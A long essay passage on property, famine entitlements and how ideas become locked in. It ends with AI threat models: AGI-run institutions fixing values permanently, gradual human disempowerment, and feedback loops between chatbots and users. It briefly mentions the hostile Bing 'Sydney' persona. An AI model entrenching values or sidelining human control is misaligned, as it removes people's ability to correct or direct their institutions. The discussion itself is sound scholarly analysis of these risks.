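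In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick showed that looking at the takings in sequence seems to produce the opposite result. Suppose a valley has 100 plots of land and 101 families arrive one after another.

1. The 100th family takes the last plot. This leaves nothing for the 101st family, so the 100th family breaks Locke's condition.
2. When the 99th family took its plot, one was left. But by step 1, the 100th family could not rightly take that plot. So the 99th family left the next family nothing that it could rightly take, and it broke the condition too.
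3. The same reasoning applies to the 98th family, the 97th, and so on back to the first.

The first family therefore did wrong by taking one plot out of a hundred. If the argument is sound, nobody may permanently take any land once we know the land will run out.

Nozick blocks the argument by weakening the condition. In his view, the 101st family can complain only if private ownership leaves it worse off than it would have been if everyone had remained free to use the land. Losing the chance to own land is not enough. Perhaps the owners grow far more food than anyone could have gathered before, and the family can earn enough to buy some. In that case the 100th family did no wrong, and the argument stops at step 1.

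The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick sets a low baseline by comparing private ownership only with a world in which nobody owns the land. The family might have done much better if it had arrived first, or if all 101 families had owned the valley together.

Another philosopher, David Schmidtz, defends appropriation by arguing that if people destroy whatever is left in common, fencing it may be the only way to leave enough for others. This is a good argument about Hardin's pasture, but it is much weaker where users have managed a common resource well, as in many of Ostrom's cases.

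Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, which allowed landowners to fence common land. The acts covered about a fifth of England. Villagers who had a legal right to graze animals usually received a plot or some money, though the plot was often too small to keep a cow. Those who had grazed animals only by custom often got nothing. Historians still disagree about whether higher farm output made up for these losses, but most of those who lost out could at least look for paid work.

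Nozick says that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and that the same applies to an owner whose water hole becomes the only one because all the others dry up. This second owner took nothing extra and did nothing wrong, but his right to the water no longer includes a right to keep thirsty people away.

Nozick, who opposed most redistribution, thus accepts that people can lose part of their property rights because of a shortage they did not cause. He also applies the limit to people who use their property independently but together push someone below his baseline. If ten people each own one of ten water holes and all turn away the same traveller, none can excuse himself by pointing out that any of the other nine could have let the man drink. Nozick's condition still doesn't determine which owner must let him in.

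### Bengal, 1943

If the owner of a water hole sells to the highest bidder, a traveller who can't pay enough goes without water, even though the owner has singled nobody out. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen argued that people can starve in the same way, through lawful sales, in a place that has enough food.

A person's entitlements, in Sen's terms, are the things they can lawfully obtain. These depend on what the person owns, what they can produce or sell, what things cost, and what the state gives them. A Bengali fisherman lived largely by selling fish and buying rice, which gave him more calories for his money than fish did. If the price of rice tripled while the price of fish stayed the same, he could go hungry even when he caught plenty of fish.

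An invented market shows how this happens without any loss of food. There are 100 bags of rice for 50 farm labourers and 50 factory workers, who each have 10 rupees and spend all of it on rice. A bag costs 10 rupees, and everyone gets one. Then the factories triple their workers' pay. The buyers now have 2,000 rupees between them, so the price doubles to 20. Each factory worker can buy one and a half bags, and each labourer only half a bag. (Real factory workers would probably not eat that much more, but better-off families and merchants also buy rice to store.)

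Sen thought something like this had happened in Bengal. War spending brought money into Calcutta and pushed up prices, and fear of shortage led people to hoard. The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees by August 1943. Farm labourers and fishermen suffered especially badly, while peasants who grew their own rice and sharecroppers who received part of the crop did better.

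Sen estimated that Bengal's food grain supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above the 1941 supply, when there was no famine. The official inquiry estimated that the famine killed 1.5 million people. Sen put the number at around 3 million, while the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later estimated about 2.1 million.

The economist Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had misread unreliable statistics and that the shortage was much larger. The historian Mark Tauger made a similar case, pointing out that the official crop figures were rough forecasts. Researchers at Bengal's rice stations had recorded severe losses in late 1942 from a fungal disease that those forecasts could easily have missed.

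If they are right, Bengal needed more food, and redistributing money could not have fed everyone. But Sen's mechanism still matters in a shortage, because incomes help explain who went without. In the invented market, losing a fifth of the rice would leave each labourer with 0.8 of a bag if everyone still had 10 rupees, but only 0.4 of a bag after the factory workers' pay rise.

Other historians put more weight on what governments did. Officials removed rice and boats from coastal districts so that an invading Japanese army couldn't use them. This also made it harder to fish and move food. Other provinces restricted grain exports. The authorities prioritized supplying Calcutta's workers, and the War Cabinet in London refused much of the shipping that Bengal needed for imports. The famine historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks the authorities could have made up the shortfall but put the war first.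 Sen also discussed many of these policies, so the dispute is partly about emphasis.

Bengal is therefore a poor example of harm produced only by small, uncoordinated acts. Its officials made large decisions that exposed particular groups to hunger. They apparently did so to win a war rather than to starve villagers, so these decisions were not attacks in the way a siege is. But an official who refuses a grain ship is in a very different position from a clerk who buys an extra bag of rice. Sen wrote that "Starvation deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance," and the clerks and merchants who added to the pressure on prices did so mostly through lawful purchases.

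The higher bidder could be another hungry person, but it could also be an army, a farmer buying grain for cattle, or a company buying power for machines.

### Losing to a competitor

A buyer who takes the last bag of rice leaves someone else without it, and people lose out to others in this way all the time. Mill noted in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who gets a job or comes top in an examination benefits from the loss of rivals, whose efforts are wasted. He thought the rivals had no legal or moral right to be spared that disappointment. In his view, society should interfere only when the winner uses force, fraud or treachery, because people in general are better off if they can pursue their aims without worrying about causing such losses.

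English judges had reached a similar result in 1410. Two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fee from 40 pence a quarter to 12. They had lost money, but the judges gave them no remedy.

Economists add that price changes usually transfer money without destroying it. If my purchase makes your rice cost a rupee more, you lose a rupee and the merchant gains one. This is a reason not to treat every price rise like pollution. But in a famine, a buyer may go without dinner for lack of a rupee that may be worth very little to the merchant.

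Mill's argument fits the schoolmasters well, because they could teach better or move to another town. It fits much worse when the loser can't compete again. After the Bengal famine, a survey led by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis estimated that about 260,000 families had sold all their rice land. When prices came down, those families had no land for the next crop and had to look for paid work alongside everyone else who had sold.

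It seems wrong to condemn an ordinary purchase just because the seller never recovered from it. Someone who bought the family's land without force or fraud could argue that they would have starved sooner without his money. And if we expected everyone to check whether a rival could survive losing, hardly anyone could open a shop.

But Mill defended competition on the grounds that it benefits people in general, so the rules under which people compete need the same justification. Rules that let a bad school close are much easier to justify than rules that let a family lose its land for a few weeks' rice. Mill also treated land differently from things people make. He wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* that it is no hardship to be excluded from what others have produced, but that it is some hardship to be born and "to find all nature's gifts previously engrossed".

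This suggests that losing is tolerable when the loser can still earn a living, and that the people who make the rules have a duty to ensure this even if no competitor has done wrong. They could provide famine relief, limit forced sales, or grant a right to reverse those sales. In 1944, legislators in Bengal gave some families who had sold land a right to recover it if they repaid the price.

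## How ideas become locked in

Legislators in Bengal could give families a right to recover their land because they could think of a different rule and enough of them would vote for it. People in memetic lock-in would keep the old rule even if they had good reason to change it.

### The book in the attic

An idea is locked in when people can no longer give it up, so agreement or tradition alone isn't enough. Nearly everyone believes that the earth goes round the sun, but astronomers would give up the belief if their measurements stopped fitting it. A family that has eaten goose every Christmas for a century can still have fish next year.

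A censor suppresses an alternative that other people still hold. In 1948 the Soviet authorities banned genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories. Soviet biologists returned to genetics fairly quickly in the mid-1960s because some of them had never stopped believing in it. If the ban had lasted until nobody remembered genetics, it might have ended in lock-in, but through a censor's deliberate act.

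Lock-in is hard to observe because it depends on what people would do if they had a reason to change. Suppose a household at the lake finds an old book on dry farming in its attic in year 35. If the neighbours read it and start sowing, they had only lacked the knowledge. They are locked in if they can follow the instructions and see the water level falling, but still can't take seriously the idea of living without the lake. An observer couldn't have told these two cases apart before the book was found.

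The word "memetic" comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who proposed in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that culture has units, such as tunes and catchphrases, that spread by copying much as genes do. He called these units memes. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people mostly rebuild ideas from hints, using what they already know, rather than copying them. Someone asked to copy a wobbly five-pointed star will probably draw a neat one, because they recognise a star and know how to draw it. Dawkins took this kind of correction as a sign that people copy the underlying instruction faithfully. Sperber replied that people are inferring, rather than copying, when they work out what somebody meant to draw.

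Memetic lock-in requires only that ideas spread by imitation and teaching, so it can happen whether or not Sperber is right. If he is right, an idea may last for centuries because each generation's minds and circumstances lead people back to it, and a change in those circumstances could end the lock-in quickly.

### The despotism of custom

Mill described something close to lock-in in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, where he called the despotism of custom a constant obstacle to human progress. He worried more about social pressure than about laws. He thought many people did not weigh custom against their own wishes, because they wished only for what was customary. The damage would become hard to repair, he thought, since "mankind speedily become unable to conceive diversity" once they are no longer used to seeing it. He therefore wanted people to be eccentric, even for its own sake, while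 others could still learn from them.

Later events went against Mill's main example. He wrote that China had been stationary for thousands of years and that only foreigners could improve it. In 1905 the Chinese government abolished the examinations in the Confucian classics that it had used to choose officials for about 1,300 years, and the monarchy fell seven years later. Foreign pressure had a lot to do with these changes, which gives Mill's claim some support, but Chinese reformers also had many ideas of their own.

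An observer may mistake silence for an inability to think differently. The economist Timur Kuran studied people who hide what they want because they fear what others will think. Suppose ten villagers all secretly dislike a custom. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak up once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first villager speaks, so the custom looks secure. But if the second villager comes to need only one other person to go first, she speaks, then the third does, then the fourth, and eventually all ten.

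People sometimes hide their real views under social pressure, which Timur Kuran called preference falsification. He used this idea to explain why the collapse of communist governments in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. An outsider can't easily tell a population that is hiding its views from one that has really lost the ability to revise its ideas.

### Copying the majority

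People can also settle on one idea without any pressure. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, call learning conformist when people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. Suppose each child looks at three randomly chosen adults and adopts whichever of two ideas most of them hold. If 60% of adults hold the first idea, the chance that at least two of the three hold it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, so about 65% of the next generation will hold it. The share rises to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over the following four generations, and is over 99% by the sixth.

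If each child copied only one adult, the share would on average stay at 60%. Conformist learning also keeps new ideas from spreading. If 10% of adults hold a new idea, only about 3% of children adopt it, even if it is better than the old one.

Besides copying the majority, real learners copy people who are doing well, and some try things for themselves. Boyd and Richerson argue that copying the majority is often sensible, because most people in a place have usually found something that works there. It becomes dangerous when conditions change and hardly anyone is still checking what works.

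### Typewriters

People often have a practical reason to do what others do. A language or a type of machine becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance can then determine which of two technologies takes over.

A simple version has two machines and a line of buyers in random order, half of whom prefer each machine. A buyer values their favourite at 10 and the other at 5.5, and each earlier sale of a machine adds 1 to its value. At first everyone buys their favourite. Eventually, by chance, one machine gets five sales ahead, which takes 25 sales on average. Then even people who prefer the other machine buy the leader, because 5.5 + 5 is more than 10. The leader gets every later sale, but if the buyers had come in a different order, the other machine could have taken the lead instead.

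The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed example of lock-in. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had those machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew them. He thought this had kept out a faster layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, and cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists soon paid for itself. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. A 1956 government study had found no good case for retraining. They added that if switching to a better keyboard paid for itself so quickly, employers would have had a strong incentive to do it.

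Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about Dvorak's keyboard, so QWERTY is poor evidence that people get stuck with something much worse, though it does show that a standard can outlast the conditions that produced it. Even if David was right, this would not be memetic lock-in, because a typist who has heard of Dvorak's layout and decides that retraining isn't worth the trouble can still change her mind. Today she can switch layouts in her computer's settings.

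### One population in five

Unlike conformity and increasing returns, an information cascade explains why sensible people, trying only to find the right answer, might all settle on the wrong one. It begins when people learn so much from others' choices that they ignore what they know themselves.

Suppose the households at the lake must choose between two kinds of seed, one of which is better. Each household runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. They then choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices but not the earlier test results. When the evidence is tied, a household follows its own test.

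1. The first household follows its own test, so its choice reveals the result.
2. If the second household's test agrees, it makes the same choice. If the test disagrees, the evidence is tied, so the household follows its own test and makes the opposite choice. Either way, its choice also reveals its result.
3. If the first two chose the same seed, the third household copies them even if its own test disagrees, because the evidence is two to one. Its choice therefore tells the fourth household nothing new. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after it.
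4. If the first two chose differently, the third household starts afresh.

The first two tests are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they split and the process starts again. The chance that everyone ends up copying the wrong choice is therefore 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five.

On average, fewer than four households choose before the copying starts, so nearly all of the thousand tests go unused. If just 101 households had voted secretly, each following its own test, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in 3,000.

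*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 30 years of research and describes cascades as blocking learning completely, but also describes mass behaviour as fragile. Both descriptions fit the seed. However many households have copied it, only two tests support it. If somebody published two new tests that favoured the other seed, the evidence would be tied and people would go back to following their own results. A cascade is therefore very different from lock-in, as long as people understand how little the copying proves.

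People may mistake each household's choice of seed for a separate test. Someone who makes this mistake after seeing 20 households choose the same seed will think the odds in its favour are 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one, when the real odds are four to one. Two new tests would hardly change this person's opinion. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin have shown that people who reason this way can become almost certain of something false.

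### Eight worlds

These ideas are difficult to test on real cultures because history happens only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same history several times. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. There were eight of these groups, or "worlds", and every song started with no downloads in each.

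In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Different worlds also had different hits. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another. In a second experiment, listing the songs in order of popularity made the download counts more prominent and increased both effects.

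Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. A follow-up study with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

These results support the idea that chance helps decide what a population likes, but they are weaker evidence that those preferences then become locked in. Each person took part only once, so nobody had a chance to grow tired of a hit. Choosing a song also matters much less than choosing a way of life, though Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside their experiment, where people also encounter critics and advertising.

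### A committed quarter

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment most directly relevant to permanence, an attempt to overturn an established convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and each person suggested a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They could see only their own pair's choices, but every group soon settled on a single name.

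The researchers then added people who had instructions to always use the same new name, whatever the consequences. In five groups, these people made up less than 25% of the total, and all five attempts to change the name failed. On average, only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the committed minority made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the ordinary members switched each time. In one case, a single extra person seems to have made the difference between failure and success.

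The change is abrupt because people choose the name that has worked best in their recent meetings. While few people use the new name, anyone who tries it usually loses money and soon goes back to the old one. Once enough people use it, the new name becomes profitable, and each person who switches makes it more profitable for the next person to switch.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and people outside a laboratory are often attached to their conventions, whereas no participant was attached to a name invented a few minutes earlier. But in a computer model where people favoured the established convention, a committed minority only slightly larger than 25% was enough to overturn it. Even when the simulated people remembered more than 100 past meetings, the minority needed was well below half the population.

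A minority with no special power or wealth overturned an established convention, even though each member of the majority would have lost money by switching alone. This counts against the idea that a convention becomes permanent once everyone follows it. But the minority came from outside and already knew the alternative. A population that could no longer think of an alternative would not produce such a minority, so the result doesn't rule out strict lock-in. It does suggest that an alternative is hard to eliminate while a fair number of people somewhere stubbornly hold to it.

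### Counting the same belief twice

Ideas might become locked in much more firmly if people repeatedly mistake echoes of their own beliefs for new evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model learns from what people write and repeats their opinions to users, who may take this as independent confirmation. The users then express those opinions more confidently, and developers train the next model on what those users write.

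The mathematical version has one AI system and a number of users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. The system combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and reports the result to everyone. Each user gives that report a weight of λ₂, without realising that their own belief is already part of it.

When confidence passes from 100 users to the system and back, it is multiplied by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights that the users and the system give to each other's beliefs. If this multiplier is 0.9, an early error fades to about half a per cent of its original weight after 50 trips. If it is 1.1, the error grows to about 117 times its original weight after 50 trips, while new measurements still arrive at their ordinary weight. Qiu and colleagues prove that a multiplier above 1 leads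 the group to a false belief, and it did in all 15 of their simulations at 1.1. With 100 users, the multiplier exceeds 1 if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

Lock-in happens this easily in the model only because nobody's trust changes. The users keep measuring the real quantity for ever, so their private estimates become very accurate, but they never trust the system less as the gap between its report and those estimates grows. Real people are often slow to notice such a gap, but few would ignore it for ever. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people usually give each member of a group less weight as the group gets bigger, and that fact-checking and information from other sources work against lock-in.

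They next simulated 100 people with a small language model and gave them opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read all their opinions. After 200 rounds, their views on each of four topics had clustered near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were instructed how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the result shows only that the mechanism can work in a simulation based on written language as well as in one based on equations.

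The third part of the paper uses WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured how varied those concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety in these subjects fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5.

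They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most gradual influences, such as a changing mix of users, should not cause a sharp bend on exactly that date. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant.

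Qiu and colleagues say this partially supports their hypothesis, but that they don't know why the drops occurred and that randomised experiments are needed. This seems fair. Even a clear result would fall well short of showing that ideas are locked in, because people who ask a chatbot about fewer subjects can still change their minds about those subjects. The models in the data also date from 2023 and early 2024, and people now use very different systems in different ways.

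### Values fixed for good

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses a much larger kind of lock-in. *Value lock-in*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of life originating on Earth. MacAskill's historical example is again China. Many schools of thought competed there until emperors suppressed most of them, and a later dynasty made Confucianism the official doctrine. Confucianism kept that position, with interruptions, for about two thousand years.

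MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, could make values last far longer. Rulers die and their successors have other ideas, but software can be copied exactly and need not age. If one group used AGI to become dominant, it might face no competing values and have no reason to change its own. He therefore wants people to preserve a variety of values and reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible. He calls one difficulty with this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

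In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill welcomes many values but pays too little attention to closed-minded people who firmly oppose his aims and will resist plans for moral progress that they find repugnant. If Schliesser is right, their stubbornness is also a reason to doubt that one set of values could take over everywhere without force.

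Several of Schliesser's readers accepted that bad institutions can last a long time, but not that anyone could make them last for ever. One was suspicious of the claim that values can be influenced today but will then stay fixed for millions of years. An evolutionary version of the objection is that, as long as people have children who differ from them, selection will favour anyone better at resisting or exploiting the established order, so both rulers and subjects will change over thousands of generations.

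In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) says MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and impose its values, or competition among many groups could eventually select the values that help their holders to spread. Hanson doubts the first, because an immortal power could still change. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, yet programmers keep altering it and it still decays.

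Hanson also thinks MacAskill's proposal could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent. A body strong enough to limit competition between nations and organise centuries of reflection would be well placed to make its own values permanent. He expects values to converge much sooner under such a body than if competition were left alone. This objection is a serious problem for MacAskill's proposal but less so for his warning, because the objection itself assumes that a central power could make values permanent.

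In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions have changed in the past because leaders died, officials misunderstood or quietly disobeyed them, and people changed their minds. An institution run by AI systems could avoid much of this drift. It could store exact copies of the minds that understood its original purpose, consult them when a new question arose, and replace any active system whose values had started to shift.

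Keeping the information intact would be the easy part. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year, and the institution resets every copy to the majority value once a year. The chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 3 in a million with three copies and about 35 in a trillion with seven. This assumes that copies fail independently, and a hidden flaw shared by all of them would survive any number of checks.

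Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can stay fixed, because the institution would lack the causes of change that Hanson's cities and clubs share. It also answers the evolutionary objection, since the systems in charge would not reproduce with variation. But it shows only that lock-in might be possible, not that anyone could build these systems or that rival powers would ever agree to hand over so much control.

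*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, an essay from the research group Forethought, predicts that new ways of making institutions last will arrive soon. This prediction depends on its author's own estimate that there is a more than one-in-three chance that AI progress will start to accelerate explosively within ten years.

### Who keeps the values fixed

Lock-in that depends on an enforcer is an important danger, but it falls outside harm without an attack. The takeover that MacAskill fears needs an enforcer, and the Chinese emperors who suppressed rival schools were enforcers. The institution in *AGI and Lock-In* also needs one, because it has to stop people from replacing it. If it deliberately takes away their chance to live by other values, its conduct resembles the siege of the lake more than the thousand households drawing water, even if it never physically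 hurts anyone.

The social pressure Mill describes is harder to classify as an attack. A villager who stops greeting a neighbour over his odd opinions may be trying to make him conform, which would be a very small attack, like those of McMahan's torturers. But another villager may avoid him because they have nothing to talk about. Both add to his isolation, and he may have no way to tell their motives apart.

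Conformist learning, increasing returns, cascades and echoes need no enforcer, but of all the lock-in processes, they have the weakest case for being permanent. New evidence can break a cascade, a committed minority can overturn a convention, and users can stop trusting a system that keeps being wrong. The strongest arguments for lock-in lasting millions of years assume that someone prevents change.

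Hanson's other route, decentralised competition, might lock in values permanently without an attacker. Suppose two societies start at the same size, and one has values that make it grow 1% a year faster. After a thousand years it will be about 21,000 times as large as the other, although neither has done anything to the other. The smaller society could adopt its neighbour's values or become insignificant by comparison. Members of the larger society could change their values, but any group that did would fall behind in the same way.

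This would be lock-in by survival, and it could continue without anyone wanting it. But the 1% advantage has to last the whole thousand years, and it depends on conditions that the societies themselves are changing. A new disease or a failed crop could give the advantage to the rare values, if anyone still held them.

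## Whether a whole society can lose every option without an attack

Rare values help in a crisis only if the people who hold them can live by them. A family at the lake that still believed in dry farming would also need land, seed and enough food to last until the first harvest. Memetic lock-in and resource deprivation can therefore do much more damage together than either can alone, because people lose both the ideas and the means to act on them.

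### Two losses at once

If people in the valley lost only the lake or only the idea of dry farming, they could still use the other to repair the loss. After losing both, hungry families can't risk their last grain on a method that nobody has seen work, and they won't look for seed if they can't imagine sowing it.

Recovery could take much longer when each loss makes the other harder to repair, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a valley that has lost only its water has a 10% chance each year of finding another way to live, and a valley that has lost only its ideas has a 10% chance each year of recovering them. If a valley lost both and the two recoveries didn't affect each other, completing both would take about 15 years on average. If each chance were only 0.1% a year until the other loss was repaired, and 10% after that, the average would be about 510 years.

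Scarcity can also make people more willing to change their ideas. China gave up its Confucian examinations under foreign pressure, and households with thirsty children may try things the previous generation would have ridiculed. Hardship probably helps people escape lock-in while they still have enough resources to experiment, but traps them once those resources run out.

Philosophers call the worst case an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The catastrophe occurs if the threat comes true. The definition doesn't require an attacker, but the loss must be enormous, so the ruin of one valley wouldn't count if the rest of humanity carried on.

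The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), divides permanent dystopias by who wants them. Most people might mistakenly want the world they have, a small group might force it on everyone else, or nobody might want it. In the last case, people can't coordinate to change how they live, perhaps because anyone who tries loses out to competitors. The lake in year 35 is like this on a small scale, since every household would be better off if they all drew less. Lock-in would more naturally produce a dystopia that people want. People in a society that had lost both its means and its ideas might be miserable and still unable to say what they would prefer.

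### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui (Easter Island) is probably the most famous example of a society said to have ruined itself. Its people also had almost nowhere else to go, since South America is 3,700 km away and the nearest inhabited island is more than 1,900 km away. Polynesian settlers had arrived by about 1250, and their descendants carved the island's famous giant statues.

In the familiar story, Easter Island's population grew to about 15,000, cut down the trees and killed off much of the wildlife. Food ran short in the 1600s, and famine and war left only 10% to 20% of the people alive. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized this story in *Collapse* (2005). He suggested that the islanders might not have noticed what they were losing, because the forest thinned slowly and few people were old enough to remember the big trees. If that were right, the island would have been a case of people using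 up what they lived on while forgetting what they had lost.

Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested whether the supposed collapse happened, using DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. All 15 probably lived after its supposed date but before the disasters of the 1860s. When a population crashes, later generations inherit their DNA from fewer ancestors, which leaves patterns in their genomes. The researchers used these patterns to estimate the population's size over about 100 generations. It was smallest about 28 generations before the 15 were born, roughly when settlers first arrived, and then grew steadily.

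More than one history could produce such a pattern, so the researchers also ran simulations with no crash and with a crash in the 1600s that cut the population to 10% or 50% of its earlier size. The simulations with no crash and growth of less than 0.3% a year best matched the real genomes. The 1,500 to 3,000 people whom European visitors reported in the 1700s were therefore probably not the remnant of a much larger society.

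The study is strong evidence against a population loss of half or more, but it doesn't rule out a smaller decline or measure damage to the island itself. People cut down trees, and rats that came with the settlers probably helped destroy the forest. As wood for canoes ran out, the islanders gave up long voyages. This was a serious loss, because their ancestors had been in contact with Native Americans at some point between about 1250 and 1430. Ordinary use of the trees seems to have helped take away the islanders' means of leaving, but the people who stayed did not die out or even dwindle.

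The documented collapse came later, and outsiders caused it. European visitors killed islanders and brought new diseases. In the 1860s, slave raiders from Peru took about a third of the islanders, few of whom returned. Smallpox then reduced the population to about 110. The raids were clearly attacks, but the Rapanui survived, and their representatives discussed the genome study with the researchers and asked for the return of their ancestors' remains.

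Rapa Nui, the best-known example of a society losing everything through its own ordinary conduct, no longer holds up, but that doesn't prove such a loss can't happen. Even if the island had ruined itself, people elsewhere would have kept other ways of living. For humanity as a whole to lose its options, a process would have to reach nearly everywhere. The fullest recent argument about such a process concerns artificial intelligence.

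### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by steering them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
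3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people lose much of both kinds of influence. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
4. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps for good.

The American economy needs people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most people have money because somebody needs their work, and shops sell what people want because they have money to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which left people plenty of other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, wages may no longer give most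 people much to spend.

Companies might hand over decisions as well as tasks to machines. A firm that has a person check every investment or order will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may go out of business. Workers may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave employers more dependent on machines.

In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If the real economy behaved this way, even ten good years for workers would be little evidence that the next year would be good too.

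But societies also look after many people whose work nobody needs, such as pensioners and people too ill to work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these people have votes and working relatives, and that no society has yet tried to support nearly everyone this way. That is true, but it also means there is no direct evidence that institutions in such a society would stop serving people. The claim is an inference from how institutions behave when they need people a little less.

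States that depend on oil revenue are the main evidence for that inference. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its people productive and fairly cooperative, but one that sells oil can pay its soldiers and buy off powerful families without asking most citizens for much. *Position* (2026), a paper, proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It predicts that governments that depend on taxing AI profits would behave like those that sell oil, and it recommends passing the token tax before governments lose the incentive to help people.

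"Gradual Disempowerment" exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudi citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed, which makes their country a better comparison for what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. A tax on AI tokens would make governments depend more on AI and less on workers for revenue, which is the shift that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

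AI could also weaken people's ability to resist a government. Rulers have always needed human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. Software to detect unrest and weapons without crews would make a revolt much harder. A government that used these tools to keep people powerless would be attacking them, even if its ministries had first bought the software just to save money.

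Culture is harder to assess. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit, because machines can also create ideas, spread them and choose between them. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, companies trained later models on text that included them, and people could easily prompt some of those models to act like Sydney. But users shared the conversations because they found them fascinating, so Sydney still relied on human interest to spread.

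*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people may never notice such a loss, because culture shapes the preferences they use to judge culture itself. Someone whose tastes AI had gradually changed would want different things. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test. People would report being content whether they had lost control of their culture or had changed their minds in the ordinary way. To tell these cases apart, we would have to see whether people could still take up an older idea if they had a good reason to.

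### How one loss spreads

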